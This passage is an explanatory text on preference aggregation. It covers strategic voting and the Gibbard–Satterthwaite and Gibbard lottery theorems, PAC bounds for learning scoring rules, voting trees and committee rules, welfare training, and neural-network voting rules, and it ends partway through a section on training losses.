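# Learning how to aggregate preferences when the people aggregated respond strategically

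## Aggregation rules, learning and strategic voting: the basics

A preference aggregation rule turns the preferences of many people into one collective choice. Elections use such rules, as do cities that set a budget from residents' rankings of proposals and companies that ask a panel of raters to choose between two versions of a chatbot's answer. Social choice theory, which studies these rules, has mostly worked by axioms. Theorists write down properties that a rule ought to have and work out which rules, if any, have them. Some researchers now fit rules to data instead. With either approach, someone who knows or guesses how the rule works can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false answer. When the rule is fitted to data, false answers can also shape the rule itself.

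### Profiles, rules and welfare

Suppose $n$ voters face $m$ candidates, which may be people, policies or anything else the group can choose. Each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. A *profile* is a list of these rankings, one for each voter. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile of reported preferences and returns a collective choice, a ranking of the candidates, or a lottery that gives each candidate a probability of winning. Voting rules are one kind of aggregation rule.

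An election with five voters shows how much the result can depend on the choice of rule. The utilities in the last column measure how much each voter values each result, whereas a ranked ballot records only the order of those utilities.

| Number of voters | Ranking | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A = 1, B = 0.9, C = 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | B = 1, C = 0.5, A = 0 |

*Plurality* gives a candidate one point for each ballot that ranks it first, so A wins by 3 to 2. The *Borda* rule uses the whole ballot, giving $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, and so on down to 0 for last. A gets 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins.

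The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, compared candidates two at a time. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Here A is one, beating both B and C by 3 to 2. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. A rule based on pairwise majorities then needs a further step to choose a winner.

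In this election, Borda passes over a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Some theorists think this disqualifies the rule. Others see it as a compromise that gives weight to a minority with strong preferences, and the utilities here support the second view. *Social welfare* scores an outcome by people's true utilities. Measured as their sum, it is 4.7 for B (three times 0.9, plus 2), 3 for A and 1 for C. The product and the minimum of the utilities, two other common measures, also put B first. All this assumes that different voters' utilities are on a common scale, which many twentieth-century economists doubted. John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen replied that people can make at least rough comparisons between individuals' utilities, and work that trains rules for welfare relies on such comparisons.

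Two properties recur in nearly all of this literature. A rule satisfies *anonymity* if it treats all voters alike, so swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. It satisfies *neutrality* if it treats all candidates alike, so swapping two candidates on every ballot swaps their places in the result. Together, these properties can force ties. When two voters rank two candidates in opposite orders, no rule with both properties can name a single winner. Worked examples usually break such ties alphabetically, which gives up a little neutrality by favouring A.

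### Two things a learner can learn

A system can learn people's preferences and combine them with a fixed rule, or it can take the preferences as given and learn the rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. In the first case, the online platform Polis tries to model its users' preferences from many features, including opinions they write in ordinary language. In the second case, people specify what an institution should achieve and an AI system designs it.

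A *learned rule* is an aggregation rule $f_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ a learner fits to data. In *imitation training* the learner adjusts $\theta$ until the rule reproduces the winners that a known rule or a judge picks. In *welfare training* it looks for the parameters that give the highest social welfare over a sample of $T$ elections:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W\big(f_\theta(P_t),\, u_t\big)$$

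where $P_t$ is the profile in election $t$, $u_t$ the voters' utilities and $W$ the welfare measure. The class of rules can be as small as a choice between plurality and Borda or as large as a neural network; *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026), for instance, trains networks that act as the voting rule while keeping anonymity and neutrality. Given the five-voter election, true utilities and only two rules to choose from, a learner compares 4.7 with 3 and picks Borda.

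Dafoe and colleagues expect that learned institutions may perform much better but be harder to interpret and prove things about. They wonder how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for being simple enough to follow and check.

### Misreports

The case for Borda depended on honest ballots. Suppose one of the three A-supporters submits the ranking A, C, B instead of A, B, C. B loses a point, A and B tie at 6, and the alphabetical tie-break elects A. That voter's utility rises from 0.9 to 1.

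Her ballot is a *misreport*: a report that differs from a person's true preferences and that she makes to change the outcome. The *misreporting gain* is the most she can obtain in this way while everyone else's reports stay fixed. With $r_i$ for voter $i$'s true ranking and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of the others, it is

$$\max_{r'} \; u_i\big(f(r', r_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

Auction researchers call this quantity regret. A rule is *strategyproof* if the gain is zero for every voter, whatever her preferences and whatever the others report. Under Borda, each A-supporter has a gain of 0.1 at the honest profile, so Borda is not strategyproof.

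The new profile is also an equilibrium, because no single voter can do better by changing her ballot. The A-supporters already have their favourite. The B-supporters already give B the most points they can and A none, and if one of them moves C to the top, C reaches only 4. Voting games tend to have many equilibria, some of them absurd. For example, it is an equilibrium for all five voters to put B first, since nobody can change the result alone. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes a standard way to weed out such equilibria, which is to assume that voters slightly prefer honesty whenever a lie would make no difference. The equilibrium with a single misreport remains under this assumption, because the other four ballots are honest and the false one decides the election.

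Both rules now elect A, with a welfare of 3, so Borda's advantage is gone. The misreporter and her two allies each gain 0.1, while each B-supporter loses a full point. The manipulation can also succeed under tie-breaking rules other than the alphabetical one. If a coin settled the tie, the misreporter would expect 0.95, which is still more than the 0.9 she gets from B. If ties went against A, two false ballots would be enough to elect A.

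Lying can also backfire if too many A-supporters do it. If all three rank B last, C rises to 5 points, and the two B-supporters can then elect C by both ranking it first, which gives C 7 points to A's 6. Total welfare would fall to 1. This outcome would not last as an equilibrium, because any one A-supporter could undo it by returning to her honest ballot. But A-supporters who cannot see one another's ballots cannot be sure that exactly one of them will lie.

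### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope to find a better rule that leaves no such opening. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that there was none worth having. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved them right independently of each other. Their theorem concerns rules that meet these conditions:

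- the rule picks exactly one winner from every profile, and chance plays no part;
- at least three candidates can win, each under some profile;
- voters may hold, and report, any ranking at all.

Every such rule either is manipulable or has a dictator, one fixed voter who always gets her first choice among the possible winners.

A proof for two voters shows why the third candidate matters. Suppose a rule is strategyproof and X, Y and Z can each win. For any fixed ballot from voter 1, voter 2's menu is the set of candidates she can make win by changing her own ballot. The rule must always elect voter 2's favourite from her menu, since otherwise she would gain by casting a ballot that elects that favourite. A few further steps show that the menu depends only on voter 1's top choice and always contains it, and that a candidate whom both voters rank first wins.

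Suppose voter 1 ranks X first and the menu contains X and Y but not Z. If voter 1's true ranking is X, Z, Y and voter 2's is Z, Y, X, then Y wins, because it is the best voter 2 can get. If voter 1 had instead ranked Z first, both ballots would have had Z on top and Z would have won. Voter 1 prefers Z to Y, so she gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. The menu must therefore contain either voter 1's top choice alone or every possible winner, and a similar argument shows that it cannot switch between these cases as voter 1's ballot changes. Voter 1 is a dictator if the menu always contains only her top choice, and voter 2 is a dictator if it always contains every possible winner. The argument requires at least three possible winners. With only two, simple majority voting is strategyproof.

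The theorem applies to learned rules as well as designed ones. A neural network that maps ranked ballots to one winner is subject to it just as Borda is, no matter how much data it was trained on. Changing the type of ballot does not help much either. Gibbard derived his 1973 result from a more general one about any procedure in which people choose among finitely many actions, so even with grades or approvals, some voters' best ballot depends on what the others do.

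Each way around the theorem relaxes one of its conditions. If every voter has a favourite point on a common scale, such as left to right or low tax to high, and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction, then choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. If people can pay or receive money, and its value to them simply adds to the value of the outcome, certain payment schemes make honesty optimal. Declaring a tie among several winners helps only if nobody has to choose among them. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the theorem applies again under any fixed method for picking one winner from the tied set.

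The revelation principle, a result from economics, guarantees that any procedure that works well when people act strategically has a counterpart with the same results, in which people simply state their preferences and have no reason to lie. This doesn't contradict the results above, because in the principle's general form, "no reason to lie" means only that honesty is best on average, given what a person believes about the others. A strategyproof rule must make honesty best against every possible set of reports.

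### Adding chance

The remaining condition is that the rule does not use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) drops this condition and lets the ballots determine a lottery over the candidates. A voter's ranking of the candidates does not determine their preferences between lotteries. Someone who ranks X over Y over Z may or may not prefer Y for certain to an even chance of X or Z. In Conitzer and Walsh's examples, a voter with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 prefers Y (2 against 1.5), while a voter with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 prefers the lottery (1.5 against 1). Gibbard therefore counts a lottery rule as strategyproof only if an honest ranking maximises the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, whatever the others report.

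He then proved that every strategyproof lottery rule is a mixture

$$d = \alpha_1 d_1 + \dots + \alpha_k d_k$$

with positive weights that add up to one, in which each component is either *unilateral* (only one voter's ballot can affect the result) or *duple* (only two fixed candidates can ever win). It is as if a random draw first selected either one person to listen to or two candidates to keep. The converse does not hold. A contest between two fixed candidates that the less popular one wins is duple, and everybody has a reason to lie in it.

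Gibbard gave two examples, both of which he called unattractive. In one, someone draws a single ballot from a hat and its first choice wins. In the other, someone draws two candidates' names from a hat, and the ballots already cast decide between them by majority. In the second lottery, a false ranking can change the result only by making the voter's less preferred candidate of the two win, so it can only hurt her.

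For the five voters, the drawn ballot elects A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, for an expected welfare of 3.68. The drawn pair elects A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, for an expected welfare of about 3.57. Both are well below the 4.7 that Borda would achieve with honest voters, but above the 3 that it achieves after one misreport. The utilities are invented, and different ones could change this order. The right comparison is still between the modest result of a rule that gives voters no reason to misreport and the result of a better rule once people exploit it.

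Two corollaries tighten the result for three or more candidates. If the rule must never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other, only lotteries over dictators remain. If it must also never choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another, the dictator must be a fixed voter. Gibbard judged mixtures of the permitted kinds "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, while Conitzer and Walsh find some of them perhaps not entirely unreasonable. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, summarizes the theorem as leaving only indecisive or unfair rules, and responds by asking for honesty only from voters whose utilities lie in a limited set. The 1977 theorem covers strict rankings. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, studied lotteries in which people choose among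 finitely many strategies of any kind.

### How often, how easily, and at what cost

These theorems establish that there is at least one profile at which somebody gains by lying. They do not show how common such profiles are, whether anyone could find the right lie, or how much would be lost if someone did. These are the questions that matter for a learned rule, because training can change the answers even though the theorems still hold.

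Conitzer and Walsh report two kinds of result on how often manipulation is possible. The first covers a very large class of voting rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. As the electorate grows, the chance that a coalition can change the result goes to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and to one if it grows faster. With a million voters, the threshold is about a thousand people, up to a constant factor. The second result, by Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz, applies to any rule that differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of profiles. The probability that a random profile is manipulable is then at least inverse polynomial in the number of voters, the number of candidates and $1/\varepsilon$. A lone voter's opportunities therefore get rarer in a large election, but not exponentially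 rare. Both results assume random profiles, and real preferences have much more structure.

Finding the lie is often simple. For Borda and many other rules that score candidates, a greedy procedure is enough. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each next place with any candidate who can be ranked there without overtaking the favourite. The A-supporter in the example puts A first, tries B in second place, sees that B would win with 7 points, tries C instead, and arrives at A, C, B. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of candidates grows. This protects against manipulation less than it first seemed to, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Walsh found that an existing algorithm could often find a successful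 misreport under instant-runoff voting quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. With only a handful of candidates, a voter can try every ranking.

A voter also needs information to misreport, and in the standard setting she knows the rule and everyone else's ballots. The prompts in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the position of voters, include the voter's true ranking, the other ballots, a description of the rule and the tie-breaking order. Voters in a real election have polls and guesses, which makes misreporting riskier, though common forms of misreporting, such as deserting a candidate with no chance, need little more than a poll.

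A misreport can also do good. In a plurality election with three voters, suppose one voter ranks X first, another ranks Y first, and the third ranks Z first, then Y, then X. Honest ballots produce a three-way tie, which X wins by alphabetical order. If the third voter switches to Y, then Y wins, and two of the three voters prefer that result. Some political theorists conclude that supporters of democracy need not worry about strategic voting. Conitzer and Walsh disagree. A candidate whom most people like can lose because everyone expects her to. Well-informed voters gain influence at the expense of the others, and everybody spends effort working out how to vote. The group also learns less about what to offer next time, because it can no longer tell from the ballots how popular the losers were.

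### Gaming the ballot and gaming the data

So far, the rule has been fixed and voters have chosen their ballots in response to it. When the rule is learned, people can also influence the rule itself, because they supply the data that determines its parameters. Let $\theta(D)$ be the parameters that a learner fits to a data set $D$. A voter who manipulates her ballot takes $\theta$ as given and changes only her own entry in the profile. She could instead manipulate the learning by changing $D$, which changes the rule, and then vote honestly.

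The five voters can do this as well. Suppose that the learner asks them for their utilities and uses the answers to choose whichever of Borda and plurality gives higher total welfare. If all three A-supporters report a utility of 0.3 for B instead of 0.9, without changing their rankings, the total welfare from Borda's winner, B, appears to be 2.9, and that from plurality's winner, A, appears to be 3. The learner then adopts plurality, and A wins even though every ballot is truthful. One false ballot was enough under Borda, but one A-supporter could not have changed the learner's choice alone, because B's apparent welfare would have stayed at 3.8 or above however low a utility she reported for B.

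Strategyproof rules protect only against the first kind of gaming. For example, a learner might choose which of two people, one A-supporter and one B-supporter, will decide every election. Both of these dictatorships are strategyproof. With honest data, the B-supporter leads 4.7 to 3, but the same three understated answers make the learner choose the A-supporter.

The two kinds are not always separate in practice. When ballots from one election become training data for the next election's rule, a voter who buries B only to win the current election also makes the learner underestimate B's support.

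## How many examples it takes to learn a rule

Even when everyone reports honestly, a learner sees only a small share of the possible profiles. Five voters and three candidates allow $6^5 = 7{,}776$ profiles, and the number grows rapidly as voters or candidates are added. The learner must therefore pick the right winner on profiles it has never seen, and learning theory provides estimates of how many examples that takes.

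### Probably approximately correct learning

The learner starts with a class of candidate rules. Profiles arrive at random from a distribution $D$ that the learner does not know. Each training example pairs a profile with a label, which is the winner that some target rule $f^*$ picks there. The *error* of a rule $f$ is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh profile from the same distribution:

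$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{P \sim D}\big[f(P) \neq f^*(P)\big]$$

Whoever wants the rule chooses $\epsilon$, the largest error they will accept, and $\delta$, the largest acceptable chance of learning a rule with a larger error. A class is *probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable* if, for any choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite number of examples is enough for every distribution and every target rule in the class. "Approximately" refers to $\epsilon$ and "probably" to $\delta$. The learner needs $\epsilon$ because a random sample can miss rare profiles, and $\delta$ because an unlucky sample can miss common ones.

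Suppose the class contains 1,000 rules, including the target, and the learner returns any rule that fits all its examples. A rule with an error above 5% fits one random example with probability below 0.95, and $s$ independent examples with probability below $0.95^s$. The chance that any such rule survives all $s$ examples is therefore below $1000 \times 0.95^s$, which is less than $1000\,e^{-0.05s}$. To push this down to 1%, the learner needs

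$$s \ge \frac{\ln 1000 + \ln 100}{0.05} \approx 230.3$$

so 231 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. A million candidate rules would take only 369, because the size of the class enters through its logarithm. Halving the permitted error, on the other hand, doubles the number of examples.

### Scoring rules

Plurality and Borda are both *scoring rules*, which give a candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. There are infinitely many possible score vectors, so counting them doesn't limit how many examples are needed to learn a rule. Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009) avoid this problem in *The learnability of voting rules*. They imagine a designer who can name the right winner for any profile she sees but cannot write down her rule. If her choices satisfy anonymity, neutrality and consistency, an older theorem implies that she is using a scoring rule,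 whether or not she knows the points. Consistency means that a candidate whom two separate groups of voters would each elect also wins when the groups vote together.

With three candidates, one can fix first place at 1 point and last place at 0, so the only unknown is the value $s$ of second place. In the five-voter election of the previous section, A gets 3 points and B gets $2 + 3s$, so B wins exactly when $s > 1/3$. If the designer names B as the winner, the learner can discard plurality ($s = 0$) and keep Borda ($s = 1/2$). With $m$ candidates, each example gives linear inequalities in the $m$ scores, and a linear program finds in polynomial time scores that satisfy all of them.

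To bound the number of examples, Procaccia and colleagues use the *Natarajan dimension*, which they call the generalized dimension. A class of rules *shatters* a set of profiles if each profile can be assigned two different possible winners such that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each profile, some rule in the class selects exactly those winners. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. On a shattered set, the learner cannot infer from the winners at some profiles which of the two possible winners is right at the others, so it has to see nearly all of them.

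With three candidates, the dimension of scoring rules is 1. They shatter the five-voter profile alone, because A wins for some values of $s$ and B wins for others. They cannot shatter two profiles, because if one profile's winner changes at $s = 1/3$ and another's at $s = 1/2$, no value of $s$ changes the second winner without also changing the first.

For $m$ candidates, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the dimension is at most $m$ and, with at least four voters and four candidates, at least $m - 3$. The upper bound holds because the choice between two possible winners at each profile depends on a list of $m$ numbers, one for each place in the ranking. Each number is the difference between how many voters rank one candidate in that place and how many rank the other there. Any $m + 1$ such lists are linearly dependent, so fixing the winners at some of the profiles can rule out one of the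 two possible winners at another.

General theorems convert the dimension $d$ into bounds on the number of examples needed. If $d$ is at least 8 and the tolerances are reasonably strict, any learner needs at least $d/(16\epsilon)$ examples in the worst case, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. For 20 candidates and 5% error, that is at least 22 examples. With five voters and 99% confidence, about 88,000 examples are guaranteed to be enough. Both bounds grow polynomially with the size of the problem, which is all the theory guarantees. The upper bound is loose because it depends on the number of bits needed to write down a profile, so it grows with the number of voters even though the bound on the dimension does not.

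### Voting trees

A *voting tree* is a knockout tournament. Candidates start at the leaves, the one a majority prefers in each pairing advances, and the candidate who reaches the root wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a tree that pairs A with B and then the winner with C elects C. The same candidate can start at several leaves, so trees can be very large.

Voting trees are hard to learn when their size is not limited. For $m$ candidates, Procaccia and colleagues constructed $2^{(m-2)/2}$ patterns of pairwise results and, for each pattern, a subtree that one particular candidate, the same each time, wins only on that pattern. Joining the right subtrees makes this candidate win on any chosen set of the patterns and lose on the rest. Seeing the results on some patterns therefore doesn't help a learner predict the results on the others. With 42 candidates, the dimension is at least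 $2^{20}$, and learning a tree to within 5% error can require more than 1.3 million examples.

Trees with at most $k$ leaves have a dimension of $O(k \log m)$, so a polynomial number of examples is enough if the tree has polynomially many leaves. The learner must still find a tree that fits the examples. Even when it knows the tree's shape and only has to assign candidates to the leaves, this problem is NP-complete. In tests with 32 candidates and 20 random tournaments, a standard solver handled chain-shaped trees far more easily than balanced ones.

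### When the target lies outside the class

So far the target has belonged to the class. If it does not, the learner can at best find the closest rule in the class, which may be a poor match. For example, under "flipped veto" each voter gives a point to their last choice and the candidate with the most points wins. Procaccia and colleagues show that no scoring rule agrees with flipped veto on more than $1/m$ of all profiles. They also prove that, in large enough elections, almost every voting rule is one that no scoring rule or small tree matches on much more than half of the profiles.

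This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof works by counting. In an election with five voters and three candidates, there are $3^{7776}$ ways to assign a winner to each profile, and relatively few scoring rules to cover them. Most of those assignments are arbitrary tables that nobody would propose as a voting rule. The result also weights all profiles equally, though they are not equally common in real elections. Procaccia and colleagues leave open whether scoring rules come close to the rules people care about.

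### Committees

In *approval-based committee* voting, each voter approves any number of the $m$ candidates and the rule picks a committee of $k$. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2021) studies rules in which a voter gives a committee $f(x,y)$ points, where $y$ is the number of candidates the voter approves and $x$ is the number of those on the committee. For example, setting $f(x,y) = x$ favours individually popular candidates, while giving one point whenever $x$ is at least 1 favours committees that represent as many voters as possible. The learner must find $f$, which has about $k(m-k)$ values.

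There are vastly more possible outcomes than in a single-winner election, because the rule can return any non-empty set of tied committees. Caragiannis and Fehrs found that the number of examples nevertheless stays polynomial. It is at least of order

$$\frac{k(m-k) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

and at most of order

$$\frac{k^2(m-k)\,\ln m\,\ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

The lower bound comes from the Natarajan dimension. The upper bound uses the graph dimension, a related measure in which each profile gets either a reference label or any other label.

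A polynomial number of examples can still be large. Caragiannis and Fehrs imagine a website that publishes a weekly list of the top 20 theatre performances. For ten weeks, it pays experts to choose the list while also collecting visitors' approvals, then fits a rule to these ten examples. With 100 performances, $f$ has about 1,700 values, and by the $d/(16\epsilon)$ bound, reaching 5% error takes at least about 2,000 weeks, or 38 years, in the worst case. The standard is strict, since a list with one wrong title counts as an error, and the task would be easier if visitors voted in regular patterns. But ten examples come with no useful guarantee. If the site restricts itself to *Thiele* rules, in which a voter's points depend only on $x$, the same lower bound falls to 23 weeks.

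Fitting a rule to the examples can also be computationally hard. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that it is hard even to decide whether some non-trivial rule of this kind would make a given committee win in a single profile, so an efficient method is unlikely even for small committees. By contrast, a linear program fits single-winner scoring rules quickly.

*A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) brings these results into one framework. It represents the number of voters who cast each possible ballot as a point in space, and calls a rule *linear* if its outcome depends only on which side of each of a fixed set of hyperplanes the point lies on. Borda is linear, for example, because whether A outscores B depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the counts. Xia shows that the Natarajan dimension of the committee rules above is less than the number of values of $f$, which sharpens the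 earlier estimate. For ten candidates and a committee of three, the dimension is at most 31. He also shows that it exceeds 121,000 if the points a ballot gives a committee may depend on exactly which candidates are on each.

The framework also covers axioms. An expert might be able to look at a profile and say which committees are fair without being able to define fairness, and the learner then has to learn the axiom itself. One such axiom is the *core*. A committee violates it if some group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates such that every member of the group approves more of them than of the committee's members. With 100 voters and ten seats, 20 voters could fill two seats, so they could object if there were two candidates for whom this held.

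Xia describes the core and many similar axioms by specifying, for every committee and every collection of ballot types, how many voters it takes to block the committee. With four candidates, there are 16 possible approval ballots and 65,536 collections of them, and a fifth candidate raises the number of collections to more than four billion. Learning an arbitrary axiom of this form therefore takes a number of examples that is doubly exponential in the number of candidates. Approximate versions of the core and other standard proportionality axioms have few parameters, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them. An expert's examples can thus settle the details of a fairness principle whose general form is known, but discovering a principle from scratch would take far too many.

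### Where the labels come from

The designer and the theatre experts supply labels for imitation training. A rule trained on these labels can reproduce the labellers' judgement with little effort, but it has no independent standard for improving on it. Procaccia and colleagues argue that a designer may find it easier to judge cases than to state her principles directly, since people rarely have a precise language for such principles.

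Welfare training replaces the judge with utilities. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, assume that the learner has a sample of elections in which it knows every voter's utility for every candidate. It looks for the scoring rule that gives the highest total utility on the sample, and later applies this rule to ranked ballots alone. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best scoring rule's expected welfare, it is enough to have a number of elections of order

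$$\frac{m \log m + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

and no method can do with fewer than order $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. The tolerance is squared here because even the best scoring rule sometimes elects the wrong candidate. The learner cannot discard a rule after one mistake and has to compare averages, so halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of elections. If the only choice is how many top places earn a point, order $\log(m/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ is enough.

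Sometimes the best rule is known in advance. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if voters' utilities are drawn independently from a distribution that treats all candidates alike, the best rule of any kind scores each place on the ballot by the average utility of a candidate ranked there. With three candidates and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, these averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The best rule is then Borda, because the scores are equally spaced.

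Boutilier and colleagues also tested learning on people's ratings of jokes, with the eight most-rated jokes as candidates. They fitted a scoring rule to 100 elections of 100 voters each, which took a commercial solver almost 24 hours because the optimisation is computationally hard. On 406 new elections, the learned rule's choice had, on average, less than 0.9% lower welfare than the best joke. Borda did slightly better than the learned rule. Boutilier and colleagues attribute this to mild overfitting, and 100 elections is far fewer than the theory requires. This is only one data set, but it suggests that when people vote honestly, learning a rule can offer little improvement over a simple fixed one. Boutilier and colleagues leave the trade-off between a scoring rule's welfare and its openness to manipulation to future work.

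Welfare training needs someone to choose the welfare measure. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to infer it from a policymaker's past decisions. They assume that the policymaker scores each option by a power mean of the utilities $u_i$ of the $d$ people affected:

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one and set how much each person counts. With equal weights, the rule ranks options by the sum of utilities at $p = 1$, by their product as $p$ approaches 0, and by the lowest utility as $p$ approaches minus infinity. Lower values of $p$ give more importance to the worst-off people.

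Suppose an official must choose between a policy that gives two people utilities of 9 and 1 and one that gives each of them 4. With equal weights, the two policies tie at $p = 1/2$, so the official's $p$ is at least 1/2 if they pick the unequal policy and at most 1/2 if they pick the equal one. With more people, the preferred policy can switch back and forth several times as $p$ rises, but the number of people, $d$, limits the number of switches. Pardeshi and colleagues use this limit to show that on the order of $\log d$ comparisons are enough when the weights are known, and on the order of $d \log d$ when the learner must infer them too. If the official picks the wrong option at random with probability $\rho$, these numbers grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is about 1.6 for a 10% mistake rate and 25 for a 40% rate.

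Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from a food-donation charity, for which earlier researchers had modelled the utilities of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations. They simulated the decisions by choosing a value of $p$ and a set of weights and generating noisy comparisons from them, then checked whether the algorithm could recover both. It recovered the weights better as the data grew, while its estimates of $p$ varied more, particularly for negative values. The test shows that the method works if the policymaker maximises a power mean, but gives no evidence that any policymaker does.

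The method also requires everyone's utilities for every option. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate these from the individuals themselves, but people could then misreport them, as the three A-supporters did when they understated their utility for B.

### The assumption behind the bounds

The PAC guarantees hold for any distribution of profiles, as long as the rule is used on profiles from the same distribution as the training examples. Procaccia and colleagues describe this distribution as unknown but "fixed throughout the learning process". Voters who respond to the rule can change the distribution, and a rule that errs on 5% of the training profiles could then err on most of the new ones.

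Learning a rule perfectly does not prevent voters from manipulating it. Suppose a learner recovers Borda exactly from honest examples, and one A-supporter then ranks B last, as in the previous section. The learned rule elects A, the correct Borda winner for the ballots it receives, but a designer who knew the voters' true rankings would have chosen B. More honest examples would not help, because the learned rule already matches the designer's choice on every honest profile.

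## Neural networks as voting rules

A scoring rule has one parameter for each place on the ballot. A neural network has thousands or millions, so it can imitate very different rules and produce rules that nobody has written down. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights. Borda treats all voters and all candidates alike by definition, but a network does so only if its design or training makes it do so.

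### From ballots to numbers

A network needs numbers as input. Numbering the candidates 1, 2 and 3 would suggest that B lies between A and C. Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, often got better results by representing each candidate as a list with a 1 in that candidate's position and 0s elsewhere. A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0) and C becomes (0, 0, 1), so the ballot A, B, C becomes nine numbers: 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

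The simplest kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, takes all the ballots joined end to end as its input. With up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, that makes 99 × 29 × 29 = 83,259 inputs. Each input has its own weights, so "voter 1 ranks A first" can count for more than "voter 2 ranks A first", and swapping the two voters' ballots can change the winner, which breaks anonymity. Neutrality also fails, because the weights for A need not match those for B. Training on random profiles pushes the weights towards equal treatment but does not guarantee it. The network also cannot accept more than 99 voters.

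An architecture called DeepSets avoids both problems with voters. It applies the same small network $\phi$ to every ballot $b_i$, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network $\rho$:

$$\text{output} = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(b_i)\Big)$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the rule is anonymous whatever the weights are, and it works for any number of voters. In the simplest case $\phi$ leaves the ballot as it is. For the five voters of the first section (three with A, B, C and two with B, C, A), the sum is then a table of how often each candidate appears in each place:

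| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If $\rho$ weights the columns by 2, 1 and 0, it produces the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 produce plurality. Rules based on head-to-head majorities need a different $\phi$ that also records which candidate in each pair a ballot ranks higher.

DeepSets processes each ballot separately before summing the results, whereas a *Set Transformer* lets each ballot's representation depend on the other ballots before they are combined. It computes three vectors from each ballot, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and replaces the ballot's representation with a weighted average of all the values, in which ballot $j$ gets more weight the better $k_j$ matches $q_i$. Reordering the ballots only reorders these averages, so averaging them in a final step makes the output independent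 of ballot order. Anil and Bao also tested a graph network, which treats the voters as points that are all connected to one another. They show that, in principle, each of the three architectures can approximate any anonymous rule that never produces ties.

None of their networks is neutral. One remedy is to run a network on every relabelling of the candidates, translate the outputs back to the original names and average them. This takes 120 runs for five candidates and over 3.6 million for ten. The graph-network rule in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* instead has both properties by design.

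### Why the output is a lottery

The last layer gives each candidate $c$ a score $y_c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_d e^{y_d}}$$

Scores of 6, 7 and 2 for A, B and C, for example, become probabilities of about 27%, 73% and 0.5%.

The network has to output a lottery, not a single winner, because training improves it in small steps. Each step depends on how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. If the network named a single winner, most tiny changes would have no effect and a few would replace the winner outright, so there would be no slope to follow. A lottery changes smoothly, and it can also split the probability evenly in a tie.

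After training, the user can elect the most probable candidate or draw the winner at random. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers the first option, and Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers the second.

### Two losses

In imitation training, every profile comes with a target winner $w$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is zero if the network gives the target a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0:

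$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\ln p_w$$

Welfare training needs no target. Its loss is the expected welfare of the lottery with a minus sign in front:

$$L_{\text{welfare}} = -\sum_c p_c\, W(c)$$

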